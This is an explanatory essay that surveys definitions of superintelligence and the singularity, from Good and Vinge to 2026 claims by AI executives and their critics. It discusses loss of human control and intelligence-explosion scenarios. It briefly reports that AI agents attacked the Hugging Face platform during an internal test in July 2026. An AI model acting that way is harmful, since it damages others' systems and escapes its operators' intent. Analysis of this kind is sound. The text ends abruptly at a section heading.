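# Has superintelligent AI already arrived, and what does deregulating on an assumption about it risk?

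## What do "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI drives change that people can no longer predict or control. Most accounts of the singularity treat superintelligence as either its cause or an early result. For decades, mostly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists used these terms. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several AI companies began using them to describe the present, and critics replied that neither had arrived.

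Part of that quarrel has little to do with facts about AI. Two people can agree that AI systems already help engineers build the next AI systems, that these systems beat experts at some tasks and fail at others, and that people still decide what gets built, yet disagree about whether the singularity has begun. One thinks it has, because a loop in which AI improves AI is running, while the other thinks it hasn't, because no machine yet surpasses people at everything. Further measurement wouldn't settle this, because they mean different things by "singularity", and both meanings have a long history.

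### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this context is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after the mathematician's death in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. This is Ulam's summary, so the wording may not be von Neumann's, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam may not have meant the term technically, but the technical sense better fits a point where the old pattern stops being a guide than a curve that shoots upward.

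The machines came in with the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument from there is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
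2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than any human can.
3. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the better machine, to its successor, and so on.

Good (1965) concluded that a machine far more intelligent than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. The first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often leave out that condition. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton.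 People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and then ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. The explosion could therefore start from a machine with the intelligence of a human genius, a much lower starting point than in the 1965 version.

Steps 3 and 4 are implicit in Good, and the philosopher David Chalmers made them explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++, or superintelligence (at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse). His argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. The last premise rests on the argument's weak point, which he called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate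 increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

That thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are no better at design. It could also fail if returns diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation is followed by 5 percent in the next and 2.5 percent in the one after. Each generation would then still improve on the last, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent better than the starting point. Good therefore claims too much when he writes "unquestionably", because his premises establish that a better machine is possible at each step, but not that the steps add up to an explosion.

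Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in its current sense, first in a 1983 magazine article and then at a symposium that NASA sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) emphasizes that people can't foresee what happens once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, when "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Without such intelligence, he thought, humanity would get only an abundance of technology that it never properly absorbed. This intelligence could come from AI in the usual sense, but also from large computer networks together with their users, from interfaces so close that the user could be considered superhuman, or from biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

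He also predicted what people would see as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. They took decades to spread when he began writing, and by 1993 he put the lag at about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Science-fiction writers had already run into an "opaque wall" across the future, and he expected people in other creative fields to meet it too. The triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

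Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further progress. The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. Hardware did not level off on his schedule. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. This removes one reason to think Vinge was wrong, but it does little to prove him right, since a large but ordinary technological boom would also bring job automation and fast-moving ideas.

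The best-known dates come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Because his dates are sixteen years apart, someone who accepts his forecast and sees human-level AI arrive should not conclude that the singularity has arrived too.

### What would count as "begun"

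Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). Each has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other: technological progress speeds up further progress, minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger, and such minds could make themselves smarter still. The strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's hardware curves to 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can predict anything past the creation of smarter minds. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim that progress would outpace those curves.

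Besides Yudkowsky's three meanings, "singularity" can also mean the loss of human control or the merging of people with machines. Vinge and Kurzweil both used these two meanings, and people still use them in the present debate.

| Meaning | It has begun when | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances fit into months or less | Whether people stay in control |
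| Limit on prediction | Forecasts that once held for decades fail for the next few years | What the new world is like |
| Loss of human control | People can no longer stop or redirect AI | How intelligent the AI is |
| Accelerating change | Each period brings more technological change than the last | Whether AI has any part in it |
| Merging with machines | Devices lift human thinking beyond that of any unaided person | Whether AI alone reaches human level |

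Accelerating change is the easiest of these to satisfy. Yudkowsky stated its core claim as change being faster now than 500 years ago, and faster then than 5,000 years ago. If that is a singularity, it began before anyone built a computer, so people learn nothing about 2026 from an announcement that it began that year.

Whether humans have already merged with machines also depends on what counts as merging. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that pairing counts, the merger began decades ago. Chalmers set a stricter threshold, with current human standards as the baseline, but he counted brain implants, and even minds that extend into their technological surroundings, as artificial. A sufficiently intelligent person enhanced in these ways would therefore be a case of AI+. He expected such enhancement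 to be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow.

The strength of the limit on prediction depends on what one wants to predict. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong version with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. Even a beginner, though, can predict that Deep Blue will win. A weaker form of the limit doesn't require a superhuman mind. Genewein and colleagues pointed out that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties about its rate widen so quickly that the average forecast may be of little use to decision-makers. Someone who says that the singularity has begun and means only this weaker limit is making a claim about forecasting.

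Loss of control can mean that no one could switch off a given AI system, or that no one could halt the development of AI as a whole. Vinge thought in 1993 that halting development was already impossible. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. On that view, people could control every machine they own and still be unable to stop AI development.

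Chalmers took the intelligence explosion to be the core sense of "singularity". He distinguished it from a loose sense, ever faster change with unpredictable consequences, and a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense comes from a thought experiment in which computers double in speed for every two years their designers work, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers's core sense requires only machines repeatedly designing more intelligent machines. Genewein and colleagues noted that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid AI takeoff, including those without a mathematical singularity, which is a finite date at which the growing quantity becomes infinite.

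Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides even the core sense into three. In the first type, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip designs, and in the third, it improves chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, since a new model takes less time to build than a new factory. A claim that "the loop is running" could be true of the software loop but not of the other two.

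### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but writers differ on how capable it must be. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires the system to be able to learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, which is much harder because the median human cannot do most of what specialists do.

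Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. Genewein and colleagues require it to be general, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the DeepMind systems that surpassed humans at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. They also require it to outperform organisations, not just individuals. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them on virtually any task, and perhaps work ten times faster. A system that only matched experts in every field would not meet this standard. It would still have far greater breadth than any single person, and they concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. The claim that superintelligence is here could therefore be true under one reasonable definition and far from true under another.

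Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The definition doesn't require AI to do all the work or the pace to increase.

People often talk as if these three came as a package, in a fixed order. They can come apart:

- AGI could exist without recursive self-improvement. The median person cannot do AI research, and a machine at that level might not manage it either. Chalmers added the case of brain emulation, a close computer simulation of a human brain, where a more faithful copy is not a more intelligent one.
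- Recursive self-improvement could run without AGI. Chalmers observed that the climb need not start at human level, so long as the system can improve itself. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already creates or selects better training data for its successors. They also warn that such loops often flatten out, as happened with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself.
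- Superintelligence could come without recursive self-improvement, if human researchers reached it by building larger systems or finding better algorithms, or if a great many AGI systems worked together as a group far more capable than its members.

Any superintelligent AI is by definition also an AGI, but it could arrive without an earlier period in which machines are merely at human level. Current models are already superhuman in many respects and deficient in others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to exceed humans on many tasks from the start. Vinge also describes routes through enhanced brains or human-machine teams, which would produce superhuman intelligence without AGI.

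### An event or a process

Some of these events, such as a laboratory finishing the first ultraintelligent machine, would happen on a particular date, but an intelligence explosion is a process. It starts when machines improve on their designers' work, continues through successive generations of machines, and ends when it meets physical limits or diminishing returns. It can also be slow by everyday standards. Chalmers wrote that AI+ would come "soon after" AI, and AI++ soon after that, but he allowed decades for each step. Someone could therefore truthfully say that an intelligence explosion had begun while superintelligence was still decades away.

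To say that an intelligence explosion has begun is partly to predict that the early gains will continue, just as historians call a border skirmish the first battle of a war only if a war follows. Someone who says it could have every present fact right and still turn out to be wrong. Genewein and colleagues doubt that the change will come as a single step, and think a series of transformations across many fields may be a more accurate picture. In that case, there may be no single date when it began.

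The black-hole image, which Vinge used in 1983, involves both crossing a boundary and reaching a centre. A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can leave, not even light. Its boundary is the event horizon, beyond which return is impossible. The singularity lies at the centre, where the equations of physics stop giving sensible answers. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon and would reach the centre only later. An observer outside cannot see past the horizon, which is why Yudkowsky chose the name "event horizon" for Vinge's claim about prediction.

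OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that AI had passed the event horizon. His claim means that there is no way back, and it implies that the singularity itself is still ahead. The classic texts disagree on whether AI development has any such point of no return. Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will, whatever governments do. Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument, and the defeaters he listed included disasters, a loss of interest and deliberate prevention.

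## Who says the singularity has begun, and who disagrees?

### What the company heads said

Altman (2025) opened "The Gentle Singularity", an essay posted on his blog on 10 June 2025, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His next sentence put humanity "close to building digital superintelligence". The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, calls the essay self-contradictory, but those two sentences are compatible. AI researchers use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, as Kahn explained in *Past the event horizon?* (2025). That moment can come well before AI becomes superintelligent.

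The process Altman thinks has started is also fairly modest. Researchers use AI tools to find better ways of building AI, and scientists had told him they felt two or three times as productive as before. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it differs from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. He described two other feedback loops. In one, the economic value of AI pays for more computing infrastructure, which was already happening. In the other, robots build more robots and the factories that supply them, which he thought wasn't far off.

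The essay may contradict itself in how it uses "singularity", the word in its title. Its image of a horizon implies that the singularity is still ahead, but Altman also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", as if the word meant the whole gradual change. He described progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve has no special point that could be a horizon.

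By July 2026, Altman no longer spoke of a horizon. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the *Relentless* podcast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He may have meant the gradual change he described in his essay, in which case the claim was not new. But he also said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence, which sounds more as if he believes he has nearly achieved it.

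Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has also moved toward saying that the singularity has begun. In February 2025 he put humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", a remark that the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites alongside Altman's in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. That July, while presenting xAI's model Grok 4, he said an "intelligence Big Bang" was just beginning, as Windows Central reported in *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*. He has argued since January 2026 that the singularity is here, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In July 2026 he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances, and in a longer version he gave as his reason that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Superintelligence would have to surpass humans at nearly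 everything, so Musk was then claiming that the singularity had arrived, but not superintelligence.

Others chose more careful words. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The phrase suggests that the singularity itself is still ahead, and even Marcus finds that version safer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta had seen "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, as Jackson reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'* (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios.

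The boldest claim came from Elon Musk and followed a mathematical result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. On 22 November, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. He named no model and offered no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) pointed out.

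Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reacted to the same proof on the same day with "Superintelligence is arriving", and gave an argument. AI models began to ace the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, in December 2024. Wang considers its problems harder than the reasoning needed for everyday engineering and business work, so he concludes that a lack of raw intelligence hasn't held models back in those fields since then. He also thinks AI research is much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. The remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial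 Superintelligence*.

Some gaps remain on that account, so Wang claims that superintelligence is near, while Musk looked at the same proof and said it had arrived. The proof is probably sound. It has passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, according to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. But a mathematician and a model produced it together, like Vinge's example of a PhD with a good workstation. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without touching the outside world, whereas a new drug has to be tested on patients. Wang's conclusion depends heavily on treating experimentation as a detail left over once intelligence is in place.

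### Wider versions of the claim

Some academics also say that a threshold has already passed, though they mean a different one. In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, who argued that current large language models already are AGI. Their standard is the flexible, general competence of an individual human being. As Erika Johnson describes it in an article for the university, they assess evidence in three tiers:

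- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 another San Diego team found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs of a kind that few humans ever make.

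They conclude that the best models meet the first two tiers, and that the third isn't necessary for general intelligence. Chen complains that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. One can accept the whole comment and still think the singularity is far off, because human-level AI is only the first of three steps in Chalmers's argument.

An obvious objection is that the comparison looks only at behaviour. We credit other people with general intelligence partly because they are built like us, and a language model that gives the same answers may be doing something else. The four authors reply that the human brain is only one way to build an intelligent system. They also argue that hallucination, the invention of false information, doesn't disqualify a model, because people have false memories. That second reply shows only that some errors are compatible with intelligence,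 and leaves open how many and what kind.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all belong to a research team at Google, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that every earlier intelligence explosion came from a new way of thinking together. They reject the idea of one giant mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence. Primates grew more intelligent as their groups grew larger, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and say the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

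Evans and colleagues see the same thing in today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, two of the three authors and their colleagues found that these steps in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contain a kind of debate, with distinct perspectives that question and correct each other. Nobody trained the models to do this. By amplifying the debate, the researchers found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Evans and colleagues conclude that the intelligence explosion "is already here", based on these findings and the growing number of AI agents that copy themselves, divide up work and collaborate with people.

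The study is decent evidence that argument helps a model reason, but it has little bearing on whether AI progress is speeding up. Their claim doesn't require a speed-up, because they define an explosion as the appearance of a new social unit of thought. Such an explosion could go on for centuries without AI ever making years of progress in months. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, two Australian academics, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), also hold that human intelligence is social and collective, but they take this as a reason to doubt that AI is about to surpass it.

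The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, put the date much earlier. "The Singularity has happened", he wrote, identifying it as the industrial revolution and saying it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that it had every feature a singularity should have. Technology grew exponentially and defeated long-term forecasts, even those of geniuses. It transformed human life in disorienting ways and removed old limits of space and time. People embraced the fusion of humans with machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies, appeared and kept expanding.

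Shalizi introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong reprinted it beside his own account of the changes since 1750. The idea fits three of the older meanings well: accelerating change, the limit on prediction and the merger with machines. It doesn't fit Good's, because no machine of 1918 designed a better one. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. Shalizi could accept that and keep his point. If the industrial revolution meets all the criteria and people still learned to govern the result, then meeting them in 2026 doesn't show that control is gone.

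### Marcus's objection, and the off switch

Marcus replied to Altman and Musk that AI meets none of the definitions of the singularity. He says technology has not grown beyond human control, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that people have not merged with computers and can still see some way into the future. He also denies that AI has become Good's machine that surpasses everyone at everything, and counts at most two tasks that current AI can do on a list of ten from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The list includes screenplays good enough for an Oscar, persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and Nobel-level discoveries, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He adds that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again, and that the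 promised age of abundance has not come.

Some of these tests don't bear on Altman's claim. His 2025 essay describes a future in which people remain in charge and ordinary life in the 2030s is much as it is now "in the most important ways". Rehiring doesn't refute his claim either, since AI could be speeding up AI research inside a few laboratories while most employers struggle to get anything useful out of it. The tests do count against Musk's November claim, because a superintelligence should be able to write a legal brief.

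Marcus is right that people could turn off today's systems, and he points out that a human at OpenAI launched the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But he also says that companies don't stop, mainly because of greed. This is close to Vinge's point that nobody can halt the race, which an off switch on each machine wouldn't change.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, set another condition in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez. He said that in a real singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas the agents in July were working on a task that people gave them. That condition is reasonable if "singularity" means that humans lose control of AI. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require it, because the docile machine that Good hoped for could also start one by designing its successor when asked.

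Marcus also complains that, as far as he knows, none of the company heads has defined "singularity", and this complaint is harder to answer. Altman comes closest with his larval self-improvement, but he uses the term in two ways in one essay. Musk's posts don't define it. Without a definition, the claim can't turn out false, so readers have good reason to supply their own before they agree or disagree.

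### Does AI have to be good at everything?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, think the comparison between human and machine intelligence fails. In an article quoted by The Week, they wrote that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. Because it talks like us, we imagine a mind that will reach our level and then pass it.

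If they are right, "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning, and neither does any date for it. Few people in this debate would dispute the premise. Marcus calls intelligence multidimensional, and Evans and colleagues more or less agree, though they still announce an explosion. But the argument for an explosion may not need a single scale of intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad, himself a sceptic, notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that its defenders may be able to restate it without any concept of general intelligence. It needs only the ability to improve AI systems and a feedback loop. A machine that was brilliant at AI research but bad at many other tasks could still set off an explosion.

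Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes a related objection. He told Live Science that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but not at common sense or at acting in the real world, and that "the singularity has got to be good at everything and change everything". He also holds that true AGI must be good at all cognitive tasks. Chen and his co-authors would answer that no human being could pass such a test. That answer works for AGI, where the standard is a person, but superintelligence is supposed to exceed the best people at nearly everything, so Seth's demand seems fair in that case.

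Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same point against Musk's November post. He said that there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that drives itself anywhere in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't come close to an untrained eight-year-old. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), some people replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry customers and drive better than people.

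The first reply answers the point about learning speed well, but the gap in ability remains. The second shows that driving is a weaker example than it used to be, but not that the problem is solved. A better defence of Musk would be that driving and tidying a room aren't cognitive tasks. The San Diego group would probably agree, since they point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. But Hawking couldn't move his hands, whereas many robots can move theirs but can't work out what to do with them. That looks like a shortfall in intelligence, which makes "unequivocal" very hard to defend.

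### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call superintelligence as people usually conceive of it "incoherent". In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose treating AI as "normal technology", a category in which they also put electricity and the internet. Normal technologies can transform the world, but they take decades to do so, and people remain in control of them.

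They distinguish three things that people often group together as "AI progress": new methods, such as large language models; useful products that companies build with them; and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve overnight, but products and adoption take longer. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but a similar learning process has taken more than two decades for self-driving cars because it is too dangerous to let them learn by crashing.

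Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and that many experiments on people or economies cause social harm, which puts hard limits on how fast they can be done. If so, what Wang calls know-how and experimentation would be most of the job.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about where the decisive change would happen. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, an AI company automates its own research, and the intelligence explosion happens inside that company before most of the economy has adapted. If that happens, the history of factory electrification is a poor guide, because AI research happens largely on computers and a company can adopt its own model the day it finishes training.

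Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit, because they expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. So the two sides could agree that AI is improving explosively in a laboratory and still disagree about whether this matters yet. I think the July incident is some evidence against the essay's claim about risk, because those agents did their damage during an internal test. But the damage was limited, and one incident can't show that unreleased systems pose greater risks than released ones.

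### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, most of what the other critics dispute, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He states the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and human history breaks with its past.

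He first shows how strong that claim is. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would need 20 years. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume faster than exponential growth, usually hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising towards a mathematical singularity. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

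Growth of this kind can last for a while and then stop. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, perhaps hyperbolically, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that rapid progress today can't establish the singularity hypothesis, which requires that progress to continue through many orders of magnitude.

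He also gives a reason to expect that it won't last, which is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, much as people fishing in an unstocked pond catch the easy fish first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money, while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. He argues that defenders of such extraordinary growth claims owe us correspondingly strong evidence, and that we should give the hypothesis a low probability until they produce it.

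The example of computer chips also shows that falling productivity need not slow progress if research effort rises fast enough to make up for it. Human researchers are scarce, so their number can't keep rising that fast. But AI researchers would be software, and each advance could add to their number or skill. Whether the extra effort would outpace the growing difficulty depends on how steeply the difficulty rises, which the example of the pond doesn't show.

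The other answer concerns the burden of proof. How extraordinary a claim is depends on what has happened before, and the rate of economic growth has jumped in the past. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* describes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that economic history is a series of growth modes, that the industrial revolution is one of them, and that a much faster one might follow. This makes a sharp acceleration less outlandish. It gives less support to the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, because a faster-growing economy is very different from a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

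Thorstad's argument is also compatible with Altman's more modest claim. Altman ended his essay by hoping that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. That describes ordinary exponential growth, which Thorstad thinks is often too slow to count as an explosion. The growth Altman describes could therefore have begun without being the explosion that the singularity hypothesis predicts.

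Klainerman doubts that the loop can run by itself. Fortune's Kahn had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine in support of Altman. It is an AI coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and keeps the versions that work, and over 80 generations it raised its score on a common programming test from 20 to 50 percent. Klainerman accepts that such systems improve parts of their own machinery, but says they don't come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares them to attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the components, but reactions that work in isolation may fail once other compounds are present, and nobody has made the parts sustain one another. He also doesn't see how a system that optimises towards a goal people have set could come up with a new framework such as general relativity.

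He is right that improving a part is much easier than keeping the whole going, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require as much as the comparison implies. A living cell has to sustain itself without the chemist, whereas AI research could speed up enormously with people still choosing the goals, checking the results and running the computers, which according to Axios they still do. An intelligence explosion may not need a breakthrough on the scale of general relativity either, if large numbers of small improvements to known methods are enough. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. That is true, but flint tools did none of the toolmaker's thinking, and the disagreement is about how much of that thinking AI can take over.

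### Do they say it because it pays?

Most of the people announcing the singularity run companies that sell AI. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please, which favours rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and reads his essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Crowcroft says that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic are talking nonsense to sustain the hype. Hindustan Times observed that Wang announced that superintelligence was approaching while Meta's Muse models trailed their rivals. TheZvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects mainly to the word "gentle" in Altman's claim, because he thinks that by default things will not be fine.

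These motives are a reason to check the claim, but they don't make it false. Company heads see unreleased models before anyone else, so they may know something others don't. Motive matters most when a speaker asks us to take his word, as Musk did in November, and less for Wang, because anyone can examine the steps in his argument.

The speakers' interests don't all favor the same answer, either. Wang built his case on a competitor's result and used it to warn about a loss of human control. But Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down, according to Common Dreams. Jensen Huang has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", though one might expect it to help his company, Nvidia, sell AI chips. Marcus has a bet that depends on his ten tasks.

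Past forecasts are a better guide than motives. Musk promised AGI by 2025, which Marcus counts among Musk's failed predictions. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and the year's mathematical results partly support him, even if people helped produce them. Altman's forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do therefore deserve a little more trust than Musk's, but this doesn't help decide whether to call that progress the singularity.

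| Speaker | Meaning used | What that meaning implies |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | AI has started to help improve AI | Begun, with superintelligence near |
| Altman, July 2026 | Undefined; perhaps the same gradual change | Begun |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI is superhuman at many things | Begun |
| Musk, November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | Begun |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Undefined; the approach to a singularity | Near |
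| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | AI that outperforms humans | Near |
| Wang, November 2026 | AI that greatly surpasses people in every field | Near |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | AI with the general competence of one person | Begun for AGI, open for superintelligence |
| Evans and colleagues | A new social unit of thought | Begun |
| Shalizi | Disorienting, unpredictable technological change | Begun, and over by 1918 |
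| Marcus | Several, above all Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far: most likely not this decade |
| Seth | AI that is good at everything and changes everything | Not begun; no date |
| LeCun | AI that can also handle the physical world | Not begun; no date |
| Klainerman | AI that sustains its own improvement without people | Far |
| Thorstad | Accelerating growth through many orders of magnitude | Probably never |
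| Narayanan and Kapoor | Superintelligence as people usually conceive of it | Never |
| Riemer and Peter | A single scale on which AI overtakes people | Never, because no such scale exists |

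## How would AI progress have to behave for there to be an intelligence explosion?

Thorstad and his opponents disagree about how fast AI adds to the effort of improving AI and how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists have an equation that compares these two rates, and several groups have recently applied it to AI. Under this equation, growth can speed up in more than one way, and not all of them lead to infinity on a finite date.

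### From steady growth to a finite date

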